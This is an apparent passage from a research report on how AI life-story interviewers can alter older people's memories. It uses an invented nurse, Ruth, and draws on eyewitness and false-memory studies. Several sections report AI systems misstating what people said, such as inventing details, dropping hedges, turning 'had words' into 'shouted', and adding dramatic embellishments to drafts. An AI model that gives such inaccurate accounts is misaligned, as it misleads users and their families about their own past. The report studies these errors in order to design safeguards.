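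Cochran and colleagues interpret this as a possible example of choice blindness combined with the misinformation effect. It resembles what an AI summary can do to Ruth, because a detective's suggestions became Mrs Hilde's "answers", which she then reviewed as her own account.

But after the review, she still told the detectives that she "could not swear" it was him. They then told her that the man she had identified was in custody, and named Lawson. She later saw his photograph in a newspaper, with a caption identifying him as the suspect. Shortly before the trial, an investigator showed her a photograph of Lawson alone and took her to the courthouse, where she saw him in person. Any of these could have made her more confident. One case can't prove that reviewing her answers changed her memory, because nobody can know what she would have said at the trial without the review.

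### Four kinds of error

A summary can misstate what someone said in several ways. Suppose Ruth had told the interviewer a little more:

"I dropped a tray of thermometers my first morning, I think there were a dozen, and Sister Doyle had words with me. I suppose the others saw. That winter a patient died, and I cried in the linen room."

The system might summarise this as follows:

"On her first morning, Ruth dropped a dozen thermometers on the freshly polished floor. Sister Doyle shouted at her in front of the other nurses, and Ruth fled to the linen room in tears."

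| Error | What Ruth said | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing about the floor | A "freshly polished floor" |
| Inference stated as fact | Sister Doyle "had words" with her | Sister Doyle "shouted" |
| Lost hedge | "I think there were a dozen" and "I suppose the others saw" | "A dozen" and "in front of the other nurses" |
| Merged events | She cried that winter, after a patient died | She cried on her first morning, after the reprimand |

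The summary also leaves out the patient's death, probably the most important thing Ruth said. She would surely notice that omission if she read carefully. The missing hedges are harder to catch because the remaining words are her own. If someone says "I think it was 1962" and the summary has "in 1962", the date will look right to them, but their grandchildren will mistake a guess for a fact.

A faithful summary doesn't need to be much longer: "On her first morning, Ruth dropped a tray of thermometers, perhaps a dozen. Sister Doyle 'had words' with her, and Ruth supposes the other nurses saw. That winter, she cried in the linen room after a patient died."

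### How often language models make these errors

Nobody appears to have counted these four errors in the summaries of an AI life-story interviewer. The StorySage team instead measured how many claims in a finished autobiography had support. The closest evidence comes from summaries of other kinds of conversation, where error rates vary widely because researchers count different things.

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) asked experienced annotators to check 192 summaries of conversations between people and a chatbot. The annotators found at least one content error in 70% of the summaries, such as an added remark, a changed meaning, a wrong speaker or events in the wrong order. They also found that 21% presented something a speaker had said as an established fact, and 30% left out at least one whole turn of the conversation. Llama 3.3, the model that wrote the summaries,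 most often skipped turns in the middle of a conversation and usually put its additions near the end of the summary. It is now an old model, so current ones would probably do better.

Police-style questioning is closer to a life-story interview. *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (2026) compares several systems that summarise it. The best system, which was built for this task, still made at least one of five kinds of error in 18% of its summaries. One kind was leaving out important context or causes from an otherwise coherent summary.

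Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are often subtle. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer questions about meeting transcripts, using software that looked for the kinds of question each model tended to answer badly and asked more of them. GPT-5.2-chat gave an unfaithful or incomplete answer 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer failures, since in a separate comparison the search found about two and a half times as many as random questioning.

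More than 60% of the failures were overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities or statements credited to the wrong speaker. Turning "had words" into "shouted" would be an overconfident paraphrase. The failures were in answers to questions, not summaries, and another language model judged the answers, so the figures are only a rough guide to what Ruth would see.

Some direct evidence shows that summaries can drop hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compares transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with summaries of them. The summaries contained significantly fewer conversational hedges, the everyday expressions people use to sound less certain. The number of formal hedges rose, but not enough to make up for the loss. Someone talking about their childhood is likely to use the conversational kind. However, the videos were about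 medicine, and summarising may affect hedges differently in Japanese and English.

Stored notes can also turn a passing remark into a description of the person. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user chatting about something else, such as organising a garage, mentions getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models then wrote notes for later use. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes recorded the remark, and one note began, "The user gets anxious easily". If Ruth jokes that she was hopeless as a young nurse, a similar note could lead the interviewer to treat her as having been an anxious beginner in every later session.

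### Asking the person to check

An AI interviewer can ask Ruth to approve the whole summary, ask her about each fact, or link each sentence to the recording. Researchers have tested methods similar to the first two on witnesses. But no one seems to have compared all three, or tested any of them on AI summaries of life stories.

The simplest approach is to present the summary and ask, "Is this right?" How many errors people catch depends heavily on how they receive the text. *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017) describes a 2007 experiment in which people looked for errors in a transcript of their own statement. Those who read it aloud found 72% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it found only 15%. A phone-based interviewer that reads Ruth a summary and asks whether it is right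 would be using the weaker method.

People should also check these summaries promptly. Sagana and colleagues had 101 people watch a film of an assault and type a statement about it. They secretly altered up to four details, asked each person to read the printed statement, and then questioned them on ten details, one at a time.

| Time before checking | Alterations noticed during the check | Total, including those named afterwards |
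|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 minutes | 74% | 89% |
| 48 hours | 75% | 88% |
| One month | 37% | 54% |

The last column includes alterations that people identified only after the researchers suggested their statement might contain some. Part of the drop after a month may be due to a new alteration that hardly anyone noticed, but the drop remained when the researchers compared only the details all three groups shared. About 97% of the original details had been correct, so people were overlooking changes to details they had once remembered accurately.

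Ruth speaks her answers, which may make it harder for her to check the summaries. Sagana and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with transcribed statements in which people noticed 55% of changes after a day and 27.5% after two weeks. On this evidence, Ruth is much more likely to notice errors in a summary she sees the same day than in one she first sees at the start of the next session.

Checking each fact makes Ruth consider every detail, as in the discussions that Stille and colleagues held. But the questions used to check can be leading. "Sister Doyle shouted at you. Is that right?" repeats the false detail, and "What did she shout?" treats it as true. In Stille's and Cochran's experiments, people had to explain or add to an altered answer, which may have helped to fix it in their minds. It would be safer for the AI to ask, "How did Sister Doyle react?" and compare the answer with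 the summary, or to show "had words" next to "shouted" and let Ruth choose.

A long session contains dozens of facts, and Ruth would soon tire of confirming them. The system could ask her to check only the places where it has replaced her wording, removed a hedge or added a feeling, along with names and numbers it may have misheard. A general notice that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that people warned about possible alterations noticed them sooner, but not more often.

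Linking the summary to the recording is promising but untested. Sagana and colleagues recommend that courts compare written statements with video recordings of the interviews, but they did not test whether this helps witnesses notice errors. Remento and Storyworth already link their printed books to recordings. It would be more useful to link each sentence of the summary to the few seconds of recording it came from, so that Ruth could hear herself say "had words" without searching through an hour of conversation.

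The recording can prove what Ruth said, but neither it nor her approval can prove what happened in 1973. If she approves the phrase "in front of the other nurses", she may mean only that it sounds plausible.

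## Writing the chapter together

After the summary, the system turns its notes into a chapter. Notes can be incomplete, but a story needs a setting, an order of events and reasons for what people do, so the software tends to supply whatever is missing. Suppose Ruth's draft reads:

"My hands were shaking as I carried the tray between the beds. The thermometers hit the floor with a crash, and the whole ward fell silent. Sister Doyle shouted at me in front of the other nurses, and I can still hear her voice ringing down the ward. That day I decided never to treat a student that way."

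Ruth had mentioned only the tray, the thermometers, the words with Sister Doyle and her guess that the others saw. The walk between the beds fills a gap, since she must have been carrying the tray somewhere. The shaking hands supply a cause, because Ruth never explained why she dropped the tray. The crash, the silence and the voice add sound to the scene. The last sentence presents how she later treated her students as a consequence of that morning.

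People do much the same when they tell their own stories. For *Spinning the stories of our lives* (2004), Elizabeth Marsh and Barbara Tversky had people keep records of how they told others about events in their lives. They said they had exaggerated, played down, left out or added something in 61% of their retellings, but called only 42% of the retellings inaccurate. According to In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*, they changed their accounts of 76% of the events they told more than once. Ruth might therefore see the shaking hands as ordinary storytelling and leave the detail in without believing that her hands shook.

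### How a slanted retelling affects memory

In *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, Tversky and Marsh (2000) tested whether telling a story with a slant changes what the teller later remembers. They had 75 students read about a week with two new roommates, each of whom did nine sociable, nine annoying and nine neutral things. A third of the students then wrote a letter recommending one roommate to a fraternity or sorority. Another third wrote to the housing office to complain about one roommate, and the rest wrote down what they remembered about one. Twenty minutes later, everyone tried to recall the whole story.

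The letter writers remembered more of the behaviour that suited their letter when the roommate they had written about had done it (4.46 items on average) than when the other roommate had (3.87). They remembered behaviour that didn't suit the letter almost equally well for both roommates. They also tended to mix up the roommates in a way that fitted the letter. Someone who had complained about Lisa might remember her leaving dirty dishes in the sink, although Rachel had left them there. Both results narrowly missed statistical significance, and the effect on correct recall was clearer for complaints than for recommendations.

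A third experiment gave stronger evidence. Students read a murder mystery with two suspects, and 37 of them wrote a prosecutor's closing speech against one suspect. Another 25 wrote down what they remembered about one suspect, without taking sides. The two groups included about the same number of incriminating facts, so they had practised those facts equally. But only the prosecutors later recalled more incriminating facts about their own suspect than about the other one. They also made more errors that counted against him.

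In the last experiment, 16 students complained about a roommate in general terms, and most mentioned no specific events. They still recalled more of that roommate's annoying behaviour than of the other roommate's (3.8 items against 2.2), though this result was again borderline.

Practice therefore can't explain the whole effect. Tversky and Marsh argue that retelling an event gives people a schema, a framework for deciding which details belong together, which they use again when they next try to remember. A chapter about a humiliating first morning could give Ruth such a schema. It might remind her of other times when Sister Doyle was harsh, or lead her to blame Sister Doyle for something another sister did.

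The comparison has limits. The students chose their own words, whereas the software writes Ruth's draft, so the draft's slant may affect her less unless she works on the text herself. But the students knew their letters were one-sided, and Ruth may not notice that her chapter is. The students were also remembering a story they had read less than an hour earlier, not something that had happened to them.

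StorySage's developers complained that GPT-4o tended to frame things positively. A flattering slant might do less harm than a hostile one, since the recommendation letters had the weaker effect on what students correctly recalled. But Tversky and Marsh point out that the annoying behaviours were also more similar to one another and directed at the reader, so their negativity may not explain the difference.

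### Forgetting what the AI contributed

Ruth could discount the chapter's additions if she remembered that they came from the software. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember what came from a chatbot, using ideas instead of life events. They asked 184 adults in Britain and the United States to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants came up with five short ideas for each problem and later expanded each idea into a sentence. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini.

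About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, then did the same for the wording. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Who did what | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Person's idea, person's sentence | 92.4% | 91.5% |
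| AI's idea, person's sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person's idea, AI's sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI's idea, AI's sentence | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at identifying whose idea it was when they had put the AI's idea into their own words. They usually claimed the idea as their own, which made them less accurate than chance.

Zindulka and colleagues describe this result as 95% lower odds of a correct answer. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. When people did everything themselves, the odds were 92.4 ÷ 7.6, or about 12.2. When they wrote up the AI's idea, the odds were 37.7 ÷ 62.3, or about 0.61. Dividing the second figure by the first gives:

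0.61 ÷ 12.2 = 0.05

The odds therefore fell by 95%. Accuracy itself fell by about 55 percentage points, from 92.4% to 37.7%.

Mixed work was probably hardest to attribute because people used the sentence as a clue to the idea's source. The test displayed the sentences but not the original ideas, so anyone who recognised their own writing could reasonably assume that the idea was theirs too. In mixed work that assumption was wrong, because the idea and the sentence came from different sources. Zindulka and colleagues add that ideas carry few sensory details to show where they came from, and that developing an idea may make it feel like one's own. In mixed work, people were also about as confident when they were wrong about an idea's source as when they were right.

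A life story is meant to be joint work, and usually Ruth supplies the memory and the software supplies the wording, as in the third row of the table. The second row is more worrying. Suppose Ruth finds the draft too polished and changes the sentence about shouting to "Sister gave me what for, with everyone watching." The wording is now hers, and in a year she may assume that the audience came from her too. Services encourage people to rewrite drafts in their own voice, which makes for a better book but may also hide where a detail came from.

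Zindulka and colleagues did not test memories of events, so this is an inference. Ruth has at least a faint memory of the ward to compare with the draft, but nobody has lived through an idea for reducing plastic waste. Forgetting who supplied a detail is also different from remembering that it happened. But if Ruth forgets that the audience came from the software, she loses her best reason to doubt it.

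Zindulka and colleagues recommend that writing tools keep a visible history of what the person and the AI each contributed, including ideas. A life-story service could highlight every detail in the draft that has no basis in the recording. The highlighting should remain after Ruth rewrites the sentence, because rewording a detail doesn't change where it came from.

### Writing a witness statement with GPT-4

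In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second security video of an apparent robbery in a shop. After 15 minutes, the participants wrote witness statements with GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary version however they liked. The other 15 used a version with instructions from a protocol for interviewing witnesses. It asked open questions about what they had already mentioned and avoided leading questions. An hour later, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video.

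The two groups remembered the video equally well, with average scores of 24.23 for the ordinary version and 24.20 for the guided one. But the guided group viewed the intruder more favourably, rating him 10.00 on a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 8.15 in the ordinary group. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unguided conversations with GPT-4 may strengthen people's existing biases about an event.

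Neither result is secure. Judging by how much the scores varied, the true difference in recall could be about three points in either direction. Of the four measures of opinion, only the judgement of the intruder differed significantly, and only narrowly (p = 0.043). With four separate tests, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one will fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck.

The study also had no group that wrote without AI and no memory test before the writing began. Equal scores therefore can't show that GPT-4 had no effect on people's memories, because both versions might have helped or harmed them equally. Zhou and colleagues had found that people's recall changed over time even in a pilot without GPT.

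The interviews give a better idea of what might happen to Ruth. People who used the ordinary version noticed some of GPT-4's inventions, such as sounds in a video that had none. One participant complained that it "added fake stuff" and got it to correct the statement. Another found its account so dramatic that it was "like a script". But people were much less sure about plausible additions, such as how many people were in the shop or what colour their clothes were, and they tended to blame their own memories. The participant who had caught the invented sound wasn't sure enough about other details to correct them, and left them in.

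Ruth would have the same difficulty with her draft. She might strike out a fire alarm, but she doesn't clearly remember whether the ward fell silent, so she can't check that sentence against her memory. A system shouldn't treat her failure to object as agreement. It could ask, "Do you remember the ward going quiet, or did the draft add that?" and remove the detail unless she remembers it herself. But asking this brings up the silence again, so it would be better to leave such details out of the first draft.

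Some participants also used GPT-4 without letting it supply the facts. One asked only for tips on how to recall an event, then wrote the statement alone. Another wrote everything down first and used GPT-4 to check the language. Ruth could similarly dictate her own version of the morning before she reads the software's. She could then compare the draft with her own account, although polishing can still turn "had words" into "shouted".

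### Text, photographs and AI-edited pictures

Many life-story books include photographs, which can mislead people about their own past. In *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, Wade, Garry, Read and Lindsay (2002) showed 20 adults faked photographs of themselves as children on a hot-air balloon ride that never happened. Over three interviews, half of the participants came to report at least a partial memory of the ride.

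In 2005, Maryanne Garry and Kimberley Wade compared the doctored photograph with a short written description of the same ride and found that the description produced more false memories. They suggested that a text may make an event feel more familiar, and that it leaves readers free to imagine the scene using their own knowledge. A photograph fixes the shape of the balloon and who was in it, so there is less to imagine and more that can clash with what a person remembers.

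In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues later gave 53 young adults both kinds of false evidence, several days apart. Half read the description first, and the rest started with the photograph. The interviewers also had them picture the scene for a minute, and sent them home with a booklet so they could think about the scene every day.

At the first interview, the description had no advantage over the photograph, so this part of the 2005 finding did not replicate. But after a week, people who had read the description first were more likely to report false memories or mental images of the ride. One of them remembered the heat of the flame and the gloves of the man who worked it. Wade and colleagues think the first piece of evidence shaped how people interpreted the second.

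They also suggest that the earlier description may have worked better because it named the person's home town. Personal details can make a false story easier to accept, and a life-story system has plenty of them. Its invented sentence about shouting would appear among correct details such as the ward, the month and Sister Doyle's name.

But these experiments don't show that a vivid chapter is more dangerous than a photograph. The false descriptions were plain and only about 45 words long, which left readers to imagine much of the scene. A detailed chapter might limit Ruth's imagination as a photograph does, or it might give her a clearer scene to mistake for a memory. Nobody in the later experiment reported anything false until the interviewer had asked them to picture the ride, so reading a draft once, without trying to imagine the scene, may have much less effect.

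Real photographs can also make people more likely to form false memories from a false story. The Psychologist describes an experiment that used a false story about a childhood incident with slime. Of the people who only heard the story, 23% formed false memories of it, compared with 65% of those who also received a genuine photograph of their school class from that year. The photograph was not evidence that the incident had happened, but it may have helped people imagine it with real faces.

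A real photograph of the ward staff could therefore be a problem beside the paragraph about shouting, because Ruth may look at the nurses and imagine them watching her. The same photograph would be safer if she saw it before anyone mentioned an audience, with a caption giving only the names and date she was sure of. *When Photographs Create False Memories* notes that photographs sometimes reduce false memories, perhaps because they limit what people imagine.

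AI tools now make it easy to alter family photographs or turn them into short videos. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects memory of the original pictures in *Synthetic Human Memories*. They showed 200 people a set of images and then gave them an unrelated task. Afterward, one group saw the same images again, while the others saw AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions.

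People who saw the edited images had 1.67 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. Videos made from the edited images had the strongest effect, producing 2.05 times as many, perhaps because a video adds movement to a detail that was already false.

The participants were remembering pictures they had seen a short time before, not their own lives. A family might still accidentally create similar problems. If an AI tool repairs the torn edge of Ruth's ward photograph, it may add a bed or nurse that wasn't there, and an animated version may give Sister Doyle a scowl. Telling Ruth that AI made the picture may not be enough, since MIT Media Lab's *AI Doesn't Just Lie* reports that such material can affect memory even when people know where it came from. The book should print the untouched original, and the system should never use an edited version to prompt memories.

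### Changing what a life means

So far, this account has treated additions to Ruth's story as a risk. Many psychologists who study life stories would object that a life story isn't meant to be a record. Dan McAdams, whose interview protocol GuideLLM borrows, uses the term narrative identity for the story people build about how they became who they are. They choose a few events and connect them in a way that gives their life unity and purpose. On this view, a book that listed only verified facts about Ruth would leave out what she wanted to pass on.

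Telling the story differently can also do people good. McAdams and his colleagues found that people who describe bad experiences as leading to something good tend to report greater well-being, though happier people may be more inclined to tell such stories. Trials have found that life review, in which older people look back over their lives in a structured way, reduces depression on average. Skowronski and Walker note that some researchers see the ability to describe one's memories to others as a hallmark in the development of the self.

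This is a good argument for letting people reinterpret their past, but it doesn't justify changing the facts. Ruth can decide that a bad morning made her a better nurse without changing her memory of what happened.

*How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events* gives evidence that the meaning people give an event can shift separately from their memory of it. In its first study, people told a story about a conflict in a relationship. Two weeks later, their view of who was to blame still leaned towards the story they had told, even when the researchers controlled for biased memory. Another study in the paper found a similar effect eight weeks after people told stories about their own relationship conflicts.

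A changed meaning can therefore last even when the remembered facts stay the same, and it can do harm. Ruth's chapter could convince her that Sister Doyle was a bully even if she never came to remember any shouting. That would be unfair to Sister Doyle, who can't reply, and Ruth's grandchildren would inherit the judgement.

The two kinds of change are hardest to tell apart when a sentence draws a lesson from an event. The table gives four sentences that might appear in Ruth's chapter.

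| Sentence | Meaning or fact? |
|---|---|
| "Looking back, I think that morning made me more patient with students." | Mostly meaning. Ruth is giving her present view of how she changed. |
| "It was the most humiliating day of my career." | Both. It is a judgement, but it also claims that she felt humiliated at the time. |
| "That was the day I decided never to treat a student that way." | Both. It dates a decision and takes for granted that Sister Doyle treated her badly. |
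| "Sister Doyle shouted at me in front of the other nurses." | Fact. Someone on the ward could have confirmed or denied it. |

The third sentence is the most likely to cause trouble. It sounds like a reflection, so Ruth may judge it by whether it expresses her values. If she was kind to her students, she will probably approve it. But the lesson depends on the shouting, so each time she tells the story for its lesson, she has a reason to keep the shouting in.

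In this invented case, we also know that the chapter's lesson is false, though it might comfort Ruth and make a good ending. Sister Doyle took Ruth into the office and spoke to her quietly. If Ruth later corrected her own students in private, she may have learned that kindness from Sister Doyle, yet the chapter makes Sister Doyle the person Ruth vowed never to resemble.

A system can help someone interpret an event without inventing facts if, as with low points, it first asks what happened and then what it meant. "Did that morning matter to you later?" lets Ruth say no, whereas "How did being humiliated shape you?" assumes that she was humiliated and that it shaped her. The chapter should present her answer as what she thinks today, not as something she decided in 1973.

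If Ruth answered that it had made her more patient, the passage could read: "On my first morning, I dropped a tray of thermometers, and Sister Doyle had words with me. I don't remember what she said. I suppose the other nurses saw. Looking back, I think it made me more patient with students who dropped things." This is less dramatic than the first draft, but Ruth supplied all of it, and she can still add the office if she ever remembers it.

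## Returning to the same memories over many sessions

A life-story service may run for months, so Ruth could come across Sister Doyle's shouting many times in summaries, drafts and reminders. She will also retell the story herself. Seeing a false detail again tends to strengthen it, while recalling an event in her own words tends to preserve what she still remembers. The effect on her memory depends partly on whether she sees the detail or recalls the event first, and on how the system presents its text.

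### Meeting the same suggestion again

In 1996, Karen Mitchell and Maria Zaragoza showed people a short police training film and then asked them 12 questions, some preceded by false statements about the film. People encountered each false statement once, three times or not at all. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase…* (O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that people mistook more of the suggested details for things in the film after three exposures than after one, and still more when the exposures came in different forms (paper, audiotape and videotape). Ruth would also get her false detail in several forms if she read it in a summary and a chapter and then heard it in a question.

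O'Donnell and her team ran two similar experiments. In the first, 267 students watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery and then read three interviews with supposed witnesses. On the final test, they had to choose between the true detail and the false one. They chose correctly 56% of the time when they had read the false detail once and 46% when they had read it three times. For details the interviews had not falsified, the figures were 70% and 68%.

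A second experiment used filmed interviews and gave a smaller difference, 61% against 54%. When the researchers compared the three exposures with a single exposure spread differently across the interviews, the difference was too small to rule out chance. They also combined 19 comparisons from 12 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.38, so repetition seems to have a modest effect.

It made no difference whether three witnesses gave the false detail or one witness repeated it. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest that people judge a detail by how easily it comes to mind, not by how many sources it has. They cite experiments in which people thought an opinion was more widely shared in a group after the same named person had repeated it. Ruth's summary, chapter and reminder may all draw on one mistaken note, but they could feel to her like three pieces of evidence that agree.

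Asking Ruth how sure she is would not solve this. Students who were more confident were usually more accurate, but this was much less true for details the interviews had falsified. Their answers about those details were little better than guesses unless they gave the highest confidence rating, and in the first experiment even that rating was a poor guide to accuracy.

All the repetitions in these experiments came within about 20 minutes, and most earlier studies also stopped at two or three. Nobody has tested a dozen repetitions over a year. Spreading repetitions over months might strengthen the effect, since people generally learn better from spaced repetition. But the effect might also level off, or people might grow suspicious of a detail that keeps coming up.

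### False childhood events over three interviews

Repeated interviews can also lead people to report events that never happened. Hyman, Husband and Billings (1995), in *False memories of childhood experiences*, asked students' parents about real events from their childhood, then interviewed the students several times about those events and one the researchers had invented. In the second of their two experiments, the invented event was spilling a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding, being in a shop when the sprinklers came on, or releasing a car's parking brake so that it rolled into something. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, give the results for the 51 students:

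| Interview | Recalled true events | Reported the false event |
|---|---|---|
| First | 88.7% | 0% |
| Second | 93.2% | 17.6% |
| Third | 95.1% | 25.4% |

The last column corresponds to none of the students, then nine, then thirteen. If the interviewers had accepted the first "I don't remember", they would have recorded no false events. When they asked again, they also supplied cues and details and stressed that they expected a full account, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the increase came from repetition and how much from the pressure.

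Students who talked about related background knowledge in the early interviews were more likely to report the false event later. Suppose the AI asks Ruth about a fire on her ward that never happened. She says she doesn't remember one, but describes the fire drills and how the nurses practised moving the beds. These true details give her most of what she would need to imagine the fire. If the AI treated her answer as progress and asked for more, it would be helping her to imagine it.

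The students' recall of true events also improved from one interview to the next. Some had probably remembered more, but others may have pieced a true event together from their parents' description, just as some did with the false story about the punch bowl. The increase in what they reported would look much the same in both cases.

Later interviews may not all add equally to the risk. In an experiment by Stephen Porter and colleagues, which Drouin and colleagues also describe, of the people who came to report a false event, 35% first did so in the first interview, 50% in the second and 15% in the third. Psychologists disagree about how many such reports reflect false memories, but the figures suggest that the second interview can matter as much as the first.

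An AI life-story interviewer might pick up a false event from a relative's mistaken caption or from a note that credits Ruth with another nurse's story, even though it has no reason to invent one. Repeatedly asking her about the event is then a danger, and some systems are designed to return to unanswered questions. StorySage, for example, uses them to prepare the agenda for the next session. A safer system would record "I don't remember" as an answer and not raise the subject again unless Ruth did.

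### What repeated recall adds

When the interviewer makes no suggestions, going back to a memory can be worthwhile. Odinot and colleagues, whose participants had two cognitive interviews about a two-minute film, counted an average of 63.4 correct details and 12.1 errors in the first interview. Adding the new details from the second interview raised the totals to 78.0 and 18.1. The second interview therefore contributed 14.6 new correct details and 6.0 new errors:

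14.6 ÷ (14.6 + 6.0) = 0.71

So 71% of the new details were correct, compared with 84% of the details in the first interview. For the people whose first interview came a week after the film, the same calculation gives 65%. Details that Ruth first mentions in her fifth session may be less reliable than those she gave at the start, although most could still be true. We don't know how far the proportion would fall after fifty years.

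Ruth's accounts will also differ from one another. Police officers and lawyers tend to distrust a witness who changes their story, but according to *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, inconsistency has little or no relation to how accurate someone's account is overall. If Ruth says in March that the ward had fourteen beds and in May that it had sixteen, at least one figure is wrong, but this is weak evidence about whether she is right about the thermometers. The system should keep both figures, with the date she gave each. If it picks one without telling her and later attributes it to her, it has made a decision that only she can make.

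However, recall preserves errors as well as the truth. Remembering something makes people more likely to remember it the same way again, and repeated recall can make them more confident in it. Once Ruth starts saying "shouted" herself, she practices the false version each time she retells the story.

### When recall makes people more suggestible

*Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (Chan, Thomas and Bulevich, 2009) reports that recalling an event made people more likely to adopt false information they were later given about it. Psychologists now call this retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. The researchers had expected that recalling the event would better prepare people to reject the false information.

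The 36 students in the experiment watched about 40 minutes of the television thriller *24*. Half of them then answered questions about 24 details, such as what a terrorist used to knock out a flight attendant, while the others played a computer game. About 25 minutes later, everyone listened to an eight-minute recap that was wrong about eight of the details. It replaced the terrorist's hypodermic syringe with a chloroform rag, for example. On a final test, students who had answered the earlier questions were about 20 percentage points more likely to give the false details.

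The researchers repeated the experiment with 60 older adults, aged about 73 on average. Early recall again increased false answers by about 20 points. The older adults remembered fewer correct details than the students but were about as likely to report the false ones. This is one of the few experiments in this field with people of Ruth's age, though, like the students, they were remembering a programme they had just seen.

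One explanation is that the questions taught people which details mattered, so after trying to remember what the terrorist used, they paid more attention when the recap mentioned it. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (Thomas, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) describes later experiments by Leamarie Gordon and Ayanna Thomas that support this. People who had taken an early test spent longer reading the sentences that contained false details. When a second task limited their attention as they read, the early test no longer increased their errors.

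Recalling a memory may also leave it briefly open to change. Experiments on animals and people suggest that retrieval can make a memory unstable, so that the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. To look for signs of this, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich had another 48 students report everything they remembered from either the programme or the recap. Those who had taken the early test recalled 21 points more of the false details than those who hadn't. The false recap also lowered their recall of the true details by 9 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 3 points for the others. This fits reconsolidation, but the researchers called the evidence tentative, because the early-test group had learned the false details better, and those details could simply have interfered with recall of the true ones.

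These experiments used specific questions, whereas Ruth's session begins with an invitation to talk. But Wilford, Chan and Tuhn (2014), in *Retrieval Enhances Eyewitness Suggestibility to Misinformation in Free and Cued Recall*, found that describing an event freely can have the same effect. It especially increased false reports of peripheral details. The increase for central details was significant only when they combined three experiments. Ruth's memory of dropping the tray would again be safer than her memory of who was watching.

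### When recall protects

Other experiments have found that early recall protects people from false information, and the results seem to differ partly because of how that information is presented. LaPaglia and Chan (2019), in *Telling a good story*, ran three experiments, each with 120 students, who watched a 25-minute film of a bank robbery. Half answered 14 open questions about it. Everyone then read false information on a screen and took a final test. The table shows how often they gave the false details in their answers.

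| How the false details appeared | After early recall | Without early recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete story | 53% | 36% |
| The same passages without the rest of the story | 36% | 37% |
| Isolated questions | 19% | 32% |
| The same questions set within the story | 36% | 24% |
| Complete story, repeated in a third experiment | 40% | 23% |
| Story with its background passages out of order | 30% | 27% |

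Early recall made people more susceptible to false details when those details came in a coherent retelling of the robbery. It had no clear effect when the researchers removed or shuffled the surrounding story, and it protected people when the false details came in isolated questions. The effect depended more on whether the text told a story than on whether it used statements or questions.

LaPaglia and Chan think that people follow the general meaning of a smooth story, so they accept a wrong detail along with the rest. They suggest that an isolated question makes people think back to the exact detail, and those who have recently recalled it are better able to notice the conflict. In the first experiment, early recall increased even the false answers that students gave with high confidence, so students weren't just choosing the story's version when they had no idea.

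The delay before the final test may matter too. Thomas and colleagues used the *24* episode with two groups of 132 students. When the test came straight after a written recap, students who had recalled the episode earlier gave the false details 34% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had not. When the test came 48 hours later, that difference disappeared. The students who had recalled the episode also gave more correct answers overall, 60% against 46%.

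That would be good news for Ruth, whose memoir is meant to last, but an experiment by Chan and Moses Langley still found the harmful effect after a week. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of how the recap was presented. Their students read it at their own pace, while Chan and Langley's listened to a recording and could not stop to think about a doubtful detail. If that is right, an interviewer that reads its summary over the phone is riskier than one that shows it on a page, but no one has compared the two directly.

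### A session that opens with recall and closes with a summary

An AI life-story session can easily follow the riskier sequence. Ruth spends half an hour recalling her first morning on the ward, then a few minutes later reads a summary that retells it as a coherent story, including the shouting. Recalling the morning has drawn her attention to the details that the summary may get wrong.

Her situation differs from the experiments in ways that could help her. The students thought they were reading a recap of the film and had no reason to think its writer knew less than they did. Ruth is reading an account of what she herself said minutes ago. She has also been recalling that morning for fifty years, so one more telling may change little. Retrieval-enhanced suggestibility in a session like hers is inferred from the experiments, and the size of any effect is unknown.

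Ruth should check her account on the same day, because people miss more changes to their own statements after a long wait. Instead of a story, the system could show her a short list of separate points, each beside the words she used. She could compare "Sister Doyle: you said she 'had words' with you" with a single remark, whereas she might read through a flowing paragraph about a humiliated young nurse without checking it. She could read the polished chapter after she has settled the facts.

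If the system starts the next session by reminding Ruth of the shouting, it repeats the suggestion before she has had a chance to recall anything. It could instead say, "Last time you talked about your first morning on the ward. Is there anything you'd like to add?" She could then describe the morning again from memory, and the system could compare the two accounts afterwards. This would give her the benefits of repeated recall that Odinot and colleagues found, without repeating the suggestion. If she has nothing to add, the conversation should move on.

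### What the system carries from one session to the next

A language model does not by itself remember earlier conversations. The software has to store something, usually notes, a profile of the user or a running summary, and give it to the model again. Each session can add to, change or merge what is stored, so errors can enter at several points.

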